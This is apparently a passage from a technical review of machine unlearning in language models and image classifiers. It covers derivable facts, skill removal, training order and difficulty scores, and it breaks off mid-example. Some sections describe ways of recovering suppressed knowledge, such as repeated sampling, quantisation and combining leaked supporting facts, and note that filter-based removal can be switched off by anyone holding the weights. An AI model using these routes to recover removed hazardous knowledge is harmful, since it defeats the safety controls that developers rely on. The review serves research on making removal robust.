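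In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tried removing facts that can be derived from other facts a model knows. They invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deriving one relationship from others. They count a fact as deeply unlearned only if the rules can't derive it from what the model still knows. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on the facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships one at a time. Removing one fact deeply can require removing more than ten others.

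Each attempt received two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set of facts (one with no unnecessary members) that the model lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. None of the four methods reached 0.8 on both measures in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7B came closest, with a recall of 0.75 when accuracy had to stay above 0.8, and an accuracy of 0.77 when recall had to be above 0.8.

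Even a recall of 0.8 would be a lenient standard. Every fact in a minimal set must be removed to block derivation of the target, so a model that has lost only 80% of the set can still derive it, unless other damage prevents this. However, the methods trained only on the target, with no retain set and no information about which supporting facts mattered. The experiment shows that ordinary unlearning doesn't reliably remove the facts from which the target can be inferred, but it doesn't show that a developer who knew those facts would fail.

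Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) next tested facts that models had learned in pretraining. Their paper shares the title *Do LLMs Really Forget?* with the later work by Reisizadeh and colleagues. They selected 200 facts that each of two models knew from a database based largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the treated model about neighbouring facts, following connections for up to three steps, and kept the answers it gave with enough confidence. They showed these answers to a stronger model, which rated from 0 to 5 how well they supported the target fact. They measured a method's effectiveness as the average proportion by which this rating fell.

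In most of their 40 settings, taking the supporting facts into account lowered effectiveness by at least 20% compared with when the judge saw only the model's answer about the target. Some of these percentages are misleading because many methods had barely removed the target, and a drop from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%. In the 12 settings where the direct score was above 0.6, the reduction was 2% to 31%. Some methods with small reductions did heavy damage. One scored 0.956 directly and 0.904 with the supporting facts, but it also changed Llama's answers to more than four fifths of the neighbouring questions.

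The judge accepted evidence short of strict proof. In one case, it inferred that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, because the model still produced the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. This inference is a good guess, which may be all an attacker needs. The minimum cut for a real fact therefore depends on how strong a clue must be to count as a route.

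### Different kinds of inference

Most of these tests use chains of facts, but *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that follow six patterns of reasoning. It tests six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Its forgetting score is the percentage by which accuracy fell, so 100 means the model got nothing right after unlearning. The table gives the scores of three methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

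| What the question requires | Gradient ascent | Task vectors | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the fact directly | 72.0 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Following a chain of facts | 82.8 | 63.5 | 33.0 |
| Applying a general rule to a case | 76.7 | 52.7 | 6.8 |
| Recognising the same thing under another name | 69.1 | 39.8 | 81.6 |
| Finding what meets several conditions | 74.7 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| Eliminating the alternatives | 33.3 | 34.9 | 81.3 |
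| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 88.6 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

Chain questions had a lower forgetting score than direct ones in only 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method, so they were not reliably harder to suppress. Elimination questions were more consistently hard to suppress with gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, scoring lower than direct questions in eight of nine combinations and tying in the ninth. Guesswork may explain part of this, since a question that rules out some answers leaves fewer to choose from. RMU showed nearly the opposite pattern on Llama.

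The researchers also tried to recover the answers by sampling several replies, repeating key words in the prompt, or storing the weights at lower precision. Recovery was often easier for the multi-step questions. After gradient ascent on Llama, for example, repeated sampling recovered 56.3% of the multi-step answers and 42.4% of the direct ones.

### Removing the supporting facts as well

The obvious remedy is to add supporting facts to the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. Its program prompts the model for facts about the subject of the target fact, then follows the connections towards the answer. It also reads possible connections from the model's intermediate layers, because the model's replies omit some. A second model then checks whether each chain of connections supports the target fact.

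Finally, the program weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and calculates a minimum cut. In the family example, suppose the model is 90% confident in each fact about Paul and 60% confident in each fact about Vera. Facts 1 and 3 would have a total weight of 1.8 and facts 2 and 4 would have a total weight of 1.2, so the program would select the facts about Vera for removal.

The researchers tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in each of two models. For each fact, they compared removing the target alone, the target with the minimum cut, and the target with every supporting fact they had found. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain loss. The first score for each model measures how far confidence fell along the supporting routes, where 1 means every route was broken. The second is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model's answer did not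 change.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: routes weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: neighbours unchanged | Gemma4-31B: routes weakened | Gemma4-31B: neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

In Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the effect of removing everything, with much less damage. The gain was smaller in Gemma, perhaps because the search missed many routes. It found 1,376 valid routes, while a search of a graph that the researchers had built from the books found 2,794. The score covers only the supporting routes. The main experiments did not retrain the treated models to see whether the facts came back.

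None of these experiments shows whether facts with larger minimum cuts are harder to remove, which is the important question for forecasting. Wang, Niu and colleagues came closest by comparing the 50, 100 and 200 facts that had the most supporting routes. The average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and then 0.73 as the set grew. The top 50 scored best, though they should have scored worst if having many routes made a fact harder to remove. However, the comparison isn't a fair test, because the number of facts to remove also changed and the search may have covered the additional facts less well. A fair test would remove one fact at a time and compare the results across cut sizes.

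### Whether the model can put the pieces together

Supporting facts are dangerous only if somebody can combine them, and language models are often bad at this when they have to answer immediately. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models (124 to 774 million weights) on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The models could give a person's birthday or name their friend correctly about 97% of the time, but they could give the friend's birthday only about 1% of the time when asked for it through that person.

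The researchers then added text to the pretraining data that combined facts about some of the people. In the best version, the smallest model answered 76% of two-step questions about people in this group who were left out of fine-tuning. For people who never appeared in such text, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in every version. The models failed on three-step questions about both groups. They seem to have learned to combine facts about particular people, but not to combine facts in general.

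This result applies only to answers given in a single pass through the network, without written working, so it doesn't show that removing a target and leaving its supports would often be enough. A model that writes down the friend's name first turns a two-step question into two easy ones. An attacker can do the same by asking two questions, or can give the answers to another model to combine, much as Wei, Niu and colleagues did with their judge. The experiment also used very small models, so it can't show how much a current frontier model can combine without writing anything down.

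Stronger reasoning can also undo a removal that used to work. In the family example with five facts, removing 1 and 4 stops anyone who can combine only two facts, because the only remaining route needs three. The same removal fails against someone who can combine three, even though the model has learned nothing new. A forecast therefore has to specify how much reasoning the model or its users can do.

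Knowledge is also harder to remove from models trained to reason in writing before answering. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to two such models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. Final-answer accuracy fell to about 31% in both, not far above guessing. But 19.7% of the smaller model's written reasoning and 31.2% of the larger model's still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right answer. The larger model's average score on three mathematics and science tests also fell from 65.7% to 48.9%. When NPO was used instead of RMU, its scores on all three fell to zero.

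The researchers then extended RMU to act on the reasoning as well as the forget-set text, while holding the model's representations of worked mathematics problems in place. Leakage fell to about 1% in the smaller model and zero in the larger one, and the average reasoning scores ended within three points of the originals. Without the mathematics problems, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. The researchers did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back. Removing knowledge also conflicts with preserving the model's reasoning ability, which allows it to rebuild a missing fact.

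### Removing skills

A skill such as solving equations or writing code applies to an unlimited number of new cases, so any forget set is only a sample of it. To remove the skill, a developer has to affect the model's performance on examples outside the forget set as well. Otherwise the model loses only its answers to the examples in the set. When the target is a fact, effects that spread to other examples are usually damage.

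Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, measured how far the effects spread. They used Llama2-7B and 21 tasks, including science questions, physical common sense, and judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). They reduced every question to two options. For each task, they first fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then on answers chosen at random, and tested it on questions it had not seen. Their measure is

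forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − ½)

A task on which accuracy falls from 90% to 60% has a ratio of 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the model does no better than guessing.

The results varied widely by task. After random-answer training, accuracy on new questions fell to 50% for one entailment task but was still 86% for an easy set of science questions. It fell to 50% for a harder set from the same source, so difficult tasks were not necessarily harder to forget. The model tended to stay accurate on commonsense tasks and lose accuracy on language tasks, with some large exceptions, such as a language task on which it still scored 97%. The researchers stopped each run if test accuracy dropped below 50%, so a score of 50% doesn't show that the forgetting was stable.

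A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess at entailment. In general, how much a model forgot depended much more on which task it was tested on than on which task it was trained on. Models forgot many tasks more thoroughly after training on a different task than after training on the same one. The broad pattern was the same in two other models, and with wrong answers instead of random ones. This is a problem for developers who want to remove one skill and keep the rest, but it is more encouraging for forecasting because it suggests that resistance is partly a stable property of the task.

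Tasks were harder to forget when their questions produced more varied hidden representations, which a developer could measure without having the answers. The model's confidence in the right answer is a more doubtful predictor, since the paper's abstract calls it weakly predictive and its conclusion says it is not predictive at all. Neither measure predicted which individual examples a model would forget. The examples a model learned first tended to be the last it forgot, but the link was modest, and the order of learning was measured during retraining after forgetting, not during the original pretraining.

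The forgetting suppressed these abilities but did not remove them. Simple probes on the model's hidden representations could identify right answers about as well after forgetting as before, even for tasks on which the model had started to guess. Zhang and colleagues were therefore predicting how well suppression would generalise, and their results may not extend to methods that alter the underlying ability.

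*GONE* (2026) partly checks the commonsense result, using single statements instead of whole tasks. It reports that commonsense relations were significantly harder to remove from Llama-3-8B than specific facts from Wikidata, and suggests that models embed common sense more deeply in their weights. A simpler explanation may be that common sense is repeated very widely and follows from many other things, so its minimum cut is very large.

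### Mathematics and coding

The best results on removing whole skills come from a method that doesn't change the weights. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, recorded the activity of neurons in four models, with 2 to 70 billion weights, while the models read school mathematics problems or Python exercises. The two kinds of prompt produced clearly separate patterns. For each skill, they defined a range of normal activity for every neuron. If the activity produced by a new prompt falls within all the ranges, the program stops the model and returns a message saying the query is not valid. For most of the skills they tested, performance on the target skill fell by more than 80%, and on other tasks by less than 10%.

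This is a filter, so anyone with a copy of the weights could switch it off. It shows that a model's activity can reveal which skill a prompt calls for, but a skill that is easy to recognise may still be hard to remove. The researchers also tested an older method that deletes neurons. It removed mathematics while preserving coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing as few as 0.01% of their neurons. The researchers suspect that the two skills share neurons, which would make this a case of entanglement.

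*Capability Provenance* (2026) traces skills to regions of the training corpus. This could help a developer decide what to leave out of the next model's training data. It would be less useful for a model that already exists, because a developer who knows which texts taught a skill still doesn't know how many other abilities now depend on it.

### Do findings about facts apply to skills?

As with facts, a model can stop showing a skill while its hidden representations still contain what it needs. This finding clearly carries over, as does the importance of the method, but the rest is less certain. A researcher can count how often a text states that Paris is the capital of France, but no sentence states how to program. The nearest equivalent is to count examples of a rule in use, as Li and Sreedhar did for grammar. Their main formula for predicting which rules survive pretraining failed. Minimum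 cuts are also hard to apply, because nobody can list the components of a skill the way Wu, Yadav and colleagues listed family relationships.

Deeb and Roger's retraining test, the best test for removal, has the same problem, because it needs facts that are independent of one another and exercises in a skill are not. A model that had lost the ability to program could relearn it from half of the exercises and then solve the rest, so recovery would not show that the ability had survived removal. The remaining option is to compare how much training the model needs to recover the skill with how much it takes to teach the skill from scratch. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li, Sun and Weng made that comparison.

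### Dangerous abilities from harmless parts

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces could seriously reduce the model's usefulness. For example, a model that has never read a plan for making a toxic chemical might still know the general chemistry, the laboratory techniques and the properties of the equipment. In terms of the family example, any cut would then remove knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

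The best reply is that a model can't work out everything by reasoning. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday, and some technical details are similar because people had to find them by experiment and few texts record them. If a dangerous project depends on such details, a developer can remove them and leave the general science alone. This fits Roger's case for removal, which is strongest for facts that are slow to rediscover. Removal can also be worthwhile without making the project impossible. If a project needs ten missing details and the model has a 90% chance of working out each one, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

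At 99% per detail, however, the figure is about 90%, so this second protection shrinks quickly as models improve. The first lasts longer, but only where checking a guess is slow or expensive. A model that can run code may be able to replace a missing fact about software by trial and error in minutes, but replacing a missing fact about a virus may take months of laboratory work. The disagreement is therefore about whether a particular dangerous ability depends on details that are slow or expensive to check, and a developer would need to establish that before choosing what to remove.

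## The order in which things were learned

Two models trained on the same data can respond differently to the same unlearning procedure because they saw the data in a different order. Researchers call this path dependence. It is a problem for forecasting because anything a developer can learn from the data alone, such as how often a fact appears or which other facts appear in the same passages, is the same for both models.

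### A proof for simple models

Developers train language models in stages, each with its own data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether unlearning can make models with different training histories all behave like the same retrained reference model. A model meets the paper's standard, retrain equivalence, if the average squared difference between its predictions and the reference's is within a chosen tolerance. The paper considers only "local" methods, which train on the forget set and use no retain set.

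The proof concerns linear regression with so many weights that many different settings fit the data equally well. A model trains on one dataset and then on another, with a penalty in each stage for moving far from its previous weights, so reversing the order leads to different final weights. If two such models then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set, the average squared difference between their predictions is eventually at least

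c · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps, and c and ρ are positive numbers that do not depend on t. The gap therefore grows exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of the models can be within the tolerance of the reference.

For example, suppose the right answer to a forget-set question is 1, and the two models predict 0.9 and 1.1. Gradient ascent pushes each prediction away from 1, so the first falls and the second rises. If each step increases the errors by 20%, the models predict about −2.8 and 4.8 after 20 steps.

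The proof uses order only as a source of an initial difference, and any other initial difference, such as one caused by a different random seed, would grow in the same way. Developers stop real unlearning runs long before the errors explode, and they usually add a retain loss, which the theorem does not cover. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether order matters in practice.

### Moving one stage of training

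Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets in turn. Three datasets stayed in a fixed order: general instructions, the TOFU author profiles and school mathematics. The fourth, 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, came first, second, third or last. The researchers then tried to make each model unlearn the refusals. The table shows how much NPO lowered the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it. A negative value means refusals became more likely.

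| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.18 | 2.21 | 3.45 | 0.68 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.31 | −0.86 |

Models forgot the refusals least when they had learned them last, which the researchers call the recency effect. They report one exception across the 15 combinations of model and method, but their table shows two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. The effect is often large. With gradient ascent, Llama3.1-8B scored 2.9 when the refusals came last and between 7.2 and 14.9 otherwise. The three earlier positions follow no consistent pattern, so recency helps with prediction mainly for the last thing a model learned.

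Earlier work suggested that the speed of forgetting depends mainly on how probable the target is when unlearning begins. This can't fully explain the results, because some Llama models with nearly identical starting predictions diverged during unlearning. Yu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the learning rate, which falls towards the end of each stage and may leave the model fitted especially closely to the last dataset. They have not tested this, because both schedules they tried include that fall. They report repeated runs with different random seeds for only one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the Llama model they tested at several learning rates, the recency effect appeared only at the higher ones.

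Models that forgot more slowly were usually damaged less, as expected if unlearning had changed them less. But with gradient ascent, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model that had learned the refusals last forgot the least and lost 55 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems, while none of the other three lost more than 18. At five times the learning rate, this model was again the slowest to forget and the most damaged. In Llama2-13B, mathematics accuracy rose after unlearning whatever the training order, and rose most when the refusals came last. Perhaps training on refusals had made the model decline some of the problems.

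Order also affected whether forgetting spread to other wordings. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was taught three replies to each of 40 unsafe requests, a refusal and two differently worded offers to help, in all six possible orders. Gradient ascent was then used against one of the offers. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted offer first, the other offer also became less likely. In the remaining four, only the targeted offer became unlikely. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model and 40 prompts, but it suggests that a test using the original wording could overstate forgetting more for some training histories than for others.

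A predictor that uses only the training data must give the same forecast for all four versions of Qwen2.5-14B. Their scores in the table range from −0.86 to 2.31, so even the best single forecast, about 0.73, misses both extremes by about 1.6. More detail about the contents of the data can't reduce that error. Such a predictor might still rank facts correctly within one model, but the experiments moved only one dataset, so they can't show whether order changes the ranking.

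### Order within pretraining

Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so common facts appear throughout the run, but a rare fact may appear only near the beginning or only near the end. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects into the data. Each time a passage appeared, the model assigned a higher probability to the facts in it, but this gain faded over the following steps. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but those gains faded faster.

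Models can almost completely forget text that they saw only early in training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with one billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted the same extra texts at different points. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, even though some appeared as many as 256 times. The model memorised more of the texts when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

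Neither experiment involved unlearning, so the results don't show how hard the facts are to remove. They do show that two facts with the same count can differ greatly in how well the model knows them, and therefore in how much there is to remove. A forecast based on counts should probably give more weight to recent appearances, at least for rare facts.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

In direct comparisons, fine-tuned knowledge has been easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. The recency effect might suggest the opposite, because fine-tuning comes after pretraining.

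*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compares real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones. The researchers fine-tuned two models that handle images and text, with seven and eight billion weights, on the invented items. They then ran the unlearning method NPO on each set with the same settings. Performance on the fine-tuned items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the pretrained items declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, some of which barely removed anything or ruined the model.

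*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 50 invented people, whom a 13-billion-weight model had learned about in fine-tuning, reduced its general ability with images by at most about 10%. Removing 20 celebrities it had learned about in pretraining reduced that ability by over 90%. However, the paper mentions using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, only for the runs on fine-tuned knowledge. If the celebrity runs changed all the weights, that could account for much of the difference.

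In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), Ma, Feng and colleagues examined how removing knowledge of particular people from a text model affects its other knowledge. When they removed invented people from Llama2-7B, three of five methods damaged knowledge of the other invented people more than pretrained knowledge. Knowledge of other celebrities was affected about as much as everything else when they removed celebrities. Only Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining would bring the removed knowledge back, and they suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

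*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* also offers a mathematical argument for the difference. For fine-tuned knowledge, the developer can go back to the weights from before fine-tuning, which costs nothing in pretrained knowledge. For pretrained knowledge, the loss on other concepts is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

Here γ is how far the target's score has to fall, and K is the most that score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights must move at least γ/K. The penalty on other knowledge grows with the square of the distance moved, at a rate set by μ, and ε₀ limits how much a small movement could improve that knowledge. With γ = 4, K = 2, μ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.1, the weights must move at least 2 units and the loss is at least 1.8.

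The weak point is the penalty, which the paper describes as a strong assumption. It requires every movement of the weights to harm other knowledge, which comes close to assuming the entanglement the argument is meant to explain. Yu and colleagues' proof relies on nearly the opposite idea, that a large model's weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on its predictions. Also, returning to the earlier weights does no harm in the calculation only because the calculation ignores everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, so a developer who wants to keep the rest of the fine-tuning can't return to them.

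Whether pretrained knowledge is harder to remove than fine-tuned knowledge also depends on the method. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used knowledge-editing methods to replace answers with refusals. AlphaEdit refines MEMIT and is meant to change the model only in directions that leave other knowledge alone, while WISE keeps its edits in a separate side memory. The table shows how much of the right answer's wording remained in Llama2-7B's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pretrained facts are general knowledge, and the fine-tuned ones come from invented contracts.

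| Method | Pretrained: forget set | Pretrained: retain set | Fine-tuned: forget set | Fine-tuned: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The two editing methods, WISE and AlphaEdit, beat gradient difference on the pretrained facts. On the fine-tuned facts, WISE left most of the target in place, and AlphaEdit destroyed most of what it should have kept. In Mistral-7B, both methods again did badly on the fine-tuned facts, but their advantage on the pretrained facts was less clear. The invented contracts form a connected network, which may make them harder to edit one at a time. Since the edits teach the model to refuse, they may only suppress the facts, as Holmov and colleagues found for ROME.

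### Whether the two findings conflict

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* seems at first to conflict sharply with the recency effect. The invented items were the last thing its models learned before unlearning, like the refusals in the last column of Yu and colleagues' table, yet the models lost the invented items quickly.

Yu and colleagues, however, kept the target the same and varied the stage of fine-tuning at which the model learned it. They never tried to remove anything learned in pretraining. The other studies compared different targets, such as celebrities and invented people, which differ in much more than when the model learned about them. The model has probably read about a celebrity in thousands of documents and connected that person to many other facts. Zhang and colleagues' modest finding that models tend to forget last what they learned first also fits the slower loss of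 pretrained knowledge, but they too compared different examples.

The measures also differ. A refusal's log probability can fall a long way before the model stops refusing, while accuracy can drop as soon as a wrong answer becomes slightly more probable than the right one. And the refusals all begin with the same phrase, so unlearning them means changing one behavior rather than many separate facts.

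Both findings could therefore be correct. Fine-tuned knowledge may generally be easier to remove than pretrained knowledge, and the most recently learned fine-tuned knowledge may be harder to remove than the rest of it. A direct test would teach models the same invented facts, equally often, at different points in pretraining and fine-tuning, then apply the same unlearning method and retrain on half of the facts. The *Hubble* models already provide the pretraining half of this test, although they have largely lost the earliest texts.

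### Benchmarks that insert their own facts

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and six of them insert their targets by fine-tuning. TOFU and MUSE do the same for text models. With this approach, retraining the reference model takes little compute. But a method that succeeds on such a benchmark may have done little more than undo a recent, shallow change, whereas dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining.

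Even when a method fails to remove fine-tuned facts on these benchmarks, the results for WISE and AlphaEdit give reason to doubt that it will also fail on pretrained ones. The benchmarks also usually insert facts immediately before unlearning, so the recency effect may make those facts harder to remove than they would be after further training. Direct comparisons suggest that the benchmarks are too easy overall, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

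One alternative is to test on things the model already knows, as Kawakami and colleagues did by selecting celebrities the model could describe accurately. This makes the target more realistic but gives up a reference model that can be retrained with little compute.

### The training records a developer would need

To take order into account, a developer would need to know at which stage the model learned the target, when it last saw it, what training followed, and how the learning rate changed. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, also help. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the task-vector method. The researchers find the weight change to subtract by training a checkpoint that has not yet seen the forget set, instead of a copy of the finished model. This worked better, probably because the finished model already knows the material.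 Checkpoints closer to the first exposure gave better results, though some from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier still helped. Rezaei and colleagues urge developers to keep an index of when their models encountered which information.

To replay a training run exactly but without the forget set, a developer needs far more detailed records. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) specifies a log that lists, for each small batch, the examples in order, the random seed, the learning rate and the update the batch contributed to. The developer also has to save the optimiser's internal state, because two models with identical weights can diverge in later training if their optimisers are in different states. The replay has to use the same software and type of hardware as the original run.

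These methods suit material that entered training late or in one place. If texts about a dangerous subject are scattered throughout pretraining, the last checkpoint saved before any of them appeared may have few capabilities, and replaying the run from there would take nearly as much compute as training a new model. Forecasting might need only a record of when, and at what stage, the material entered training, but outside researchers have such records only for open projects such as OLMo and Pythia.

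## Difficulty scores computed before removal

A difficulty score estimates, before removal is attempted, how hard each example will be to remove. A crude score counts how often a fact appears in the training data. Since 2024, researchers have proposed scores based on the model's weights or its training run instead. These scores do not all define difficulty the same way, and an example that is very hard by one can be easy by another.

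### Searching for the hardest examples

Experimenters usually test unlearning on image classifiers with a forget set chosen at random, so the result depends partly on luck. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, wanted a stricter test and searched the training data for the set that would resist unlearning most, which they call the worst-case forget set. Each image z_i gets a number w_i, which is 1 if the image belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The search looks for the w that minimises

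Σ w_i · ℓ(θ_u(w), z_i) + γ‖w‖²

Here θ_u(w) stands for the model's weights after unlearning the chosen set, and ℓ is the loss on one image. A low sum means the model still does well on the images it should have forgotten. The γ term keeps the search stable.

The program has to unlearn a candidate set to test it. It runs ten passes of unlearning, adjusts w, and typically repeats this 20 times. In principle, each adjustment should also account for how changing w would change the unlearned model, but this takes a great deal of computation. The researchers avoid it by using only the sign of each gradient to update the model, which makes the term for this effect zero. They also let w take values between 0 and 1 during the search, so the final values rank all the images.

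The worst-case images selected from CIFAR-10 were redundant. When Fan and colleagues retrained a classifier without them, it got none of them wrong, though they made up 10% of the images. A classifier retrained without a random 10% got 5.3% of the missing images wrong. In a collection of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women, blond women made up a large part of the worst-case set.

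These sets are hard only if the goal is for the model to get the images wrong; they are easier than random sets if the goal is to match a retrained model. All five methods that do not change labels came closer to the retrained model on the worst-case 10% than on a random 10%, based on the average gap across four measures of accuracy and forgetting. The four methods that train on wrong labels had gaps of 25 to 37 points instead of 2 to 7, because they forced errors on images that a retrained model labels correctly. Zhao and colleagues had found the same difference between the two goals when they sorted images by memorisation score.

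This search measures the relevant kind of difficulty, because a safety plan depends on what survives removal. But it finds hard examples by trying to remove them, so it is a stress test and doesn't predict in advance which examples will be hard to remove.

### Per-instance privacy losses

Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, start from the goal of matching a retrained model. Their theory assumes that training adds random noise to every update, so that the same data can lead to many different final models. Let μ be the distribution of models trained with a particular example and ν the distribution of models trained without it. The Rényi divergence between them is

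D_α(μ‖ν) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_ν[(μ/ν)^α]

This is zero if the example doesn't change the distribution. A higher α gives more weight to models that are much more likely with the example than without it.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a neural network, but the researchers adapt a result from privacy theory that gives an upper limit, the per-instance privacy loss:

P(x, α) = Σ_t C_t · ln E[f_t(‖g(x, w_t)‖)]

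The sum runs over the training steps. At each step t, g is the gradient of the loss on example x, f_t is a function that grows with the size of that gradient, and C_t is a constant. An example with a large gradient changes the weights too much for the noise to hide. A clear photograph of a cat soon stops producing large gradients, while a mislabelled one may keep producing them for most of training.

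The unlearning method in the theory is further noisy training on the retain set alone. In simplified form, the number of steps that is enough to bring the model within a distance δ of a retrained one is

k = A · ln((B·P + C)/δ)

where A, B and C do not depend on the example. Difficulty therefore grows slowly with the score. If A is 100 and P is large, doubling P adds about 69 steps.

To estimate P, the researchers measured each image's gradient at 35 checkpoints from a single training run. By their estimate, this took about 20% of training time. A developer interested in a small forget set would need gradients only for the examples in that set, but would still need the checkpoints.

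They ranked the images in CIFAR-10 by this estimate and took five forget sets of 1,000 images, from the lowest scores to the highest. For each set, they fine-tuned the model on the remaining images and timed how long it took to come within 5% of a retrained reference model. The measures included accuracy on the forget set and a membership inference attack, which tries to infer from a model's output whether an image was in its training data. Sets with higher scores took longer. The pattern held for ordinary training without added noise, for a variant of fine-tuning that pushes weights towards zero, for a second dataset, and for a second type of network. The formula requires a noise level, which ordinary training doesn't have, so the researchers assumed a small one. The ranking barely changed between very small values, but the correlation between rankings at the two largest values they compared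 was only 0.70.

Sepahvand and colleagues also made the most thorough comparison with simpler scores. The average size of an image's gradient, the model's average confidence in the right label, and the size of its error halfway through training all correlated strongly with privacy loss. But the 600, 1,000 or 2,000 images with the highest privacy losses took longer to unlearn than the top images by any of those measures. This shows that privacy loss is better at finding extreme cases, but not that it ranks ordinary ones better.

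Images like those in Fan and colleagues' worst-case sets would probably have low privacy losses, because a model trained without them behaves much the same. The two approaches rate different images as hard because they use different goals for unlearning. Studies of memorisation also reach conflicting conclusions for this reason. *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* (2026) compares treated networks with retrained ones and concludes that highly memorised examples are harder to unlearn. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, prove for a small image network that stronger memorisation makes forgetting easier, but they count unlearning as successful when it drives the weights away from the original solution. In their analysis, examples with much in common affect the loss in similar directions, so training on the retain set cancels the attempt to forget.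 Unusual examples that the model has memorised have less in common with the retain set, so they are easier to forget.

### Memory Removal Difficulty

Privacy losses have so far been tested only on image classifiers. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, designed a score for text that needs no record of training. They took the idea from brain injuries, which tend to spare long-term memories when they are minor. Their Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD) adds a little random noise to all the model's weights and measures how far the likelihood of an example moves:

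MRD(x) = | E_δ Σ_t (P_t(θ) − P_t(θ + δ)) / P_t(θ) |

P_t is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to token t, δ is the noise, and E_δ is an average over many draws of it. A low MRD means the noise barely changed the probabilities of the example's tokens, which should make the example hard to unlearn. The calculation needs the weights but no gradients, training data or trial unlearning. With the 200 draws the researchers used, the model processes each example about 200 times.

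To illustrate the score, suppose a toy model has one weight, the noise raises or lowers that weight by 0.1 with equal probability, and each fact is a single token.

| | Log probability now | Weight raised | Weight lowered | Relative changes | MRD by the formula | MRD by the published algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.2 and −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fact B | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

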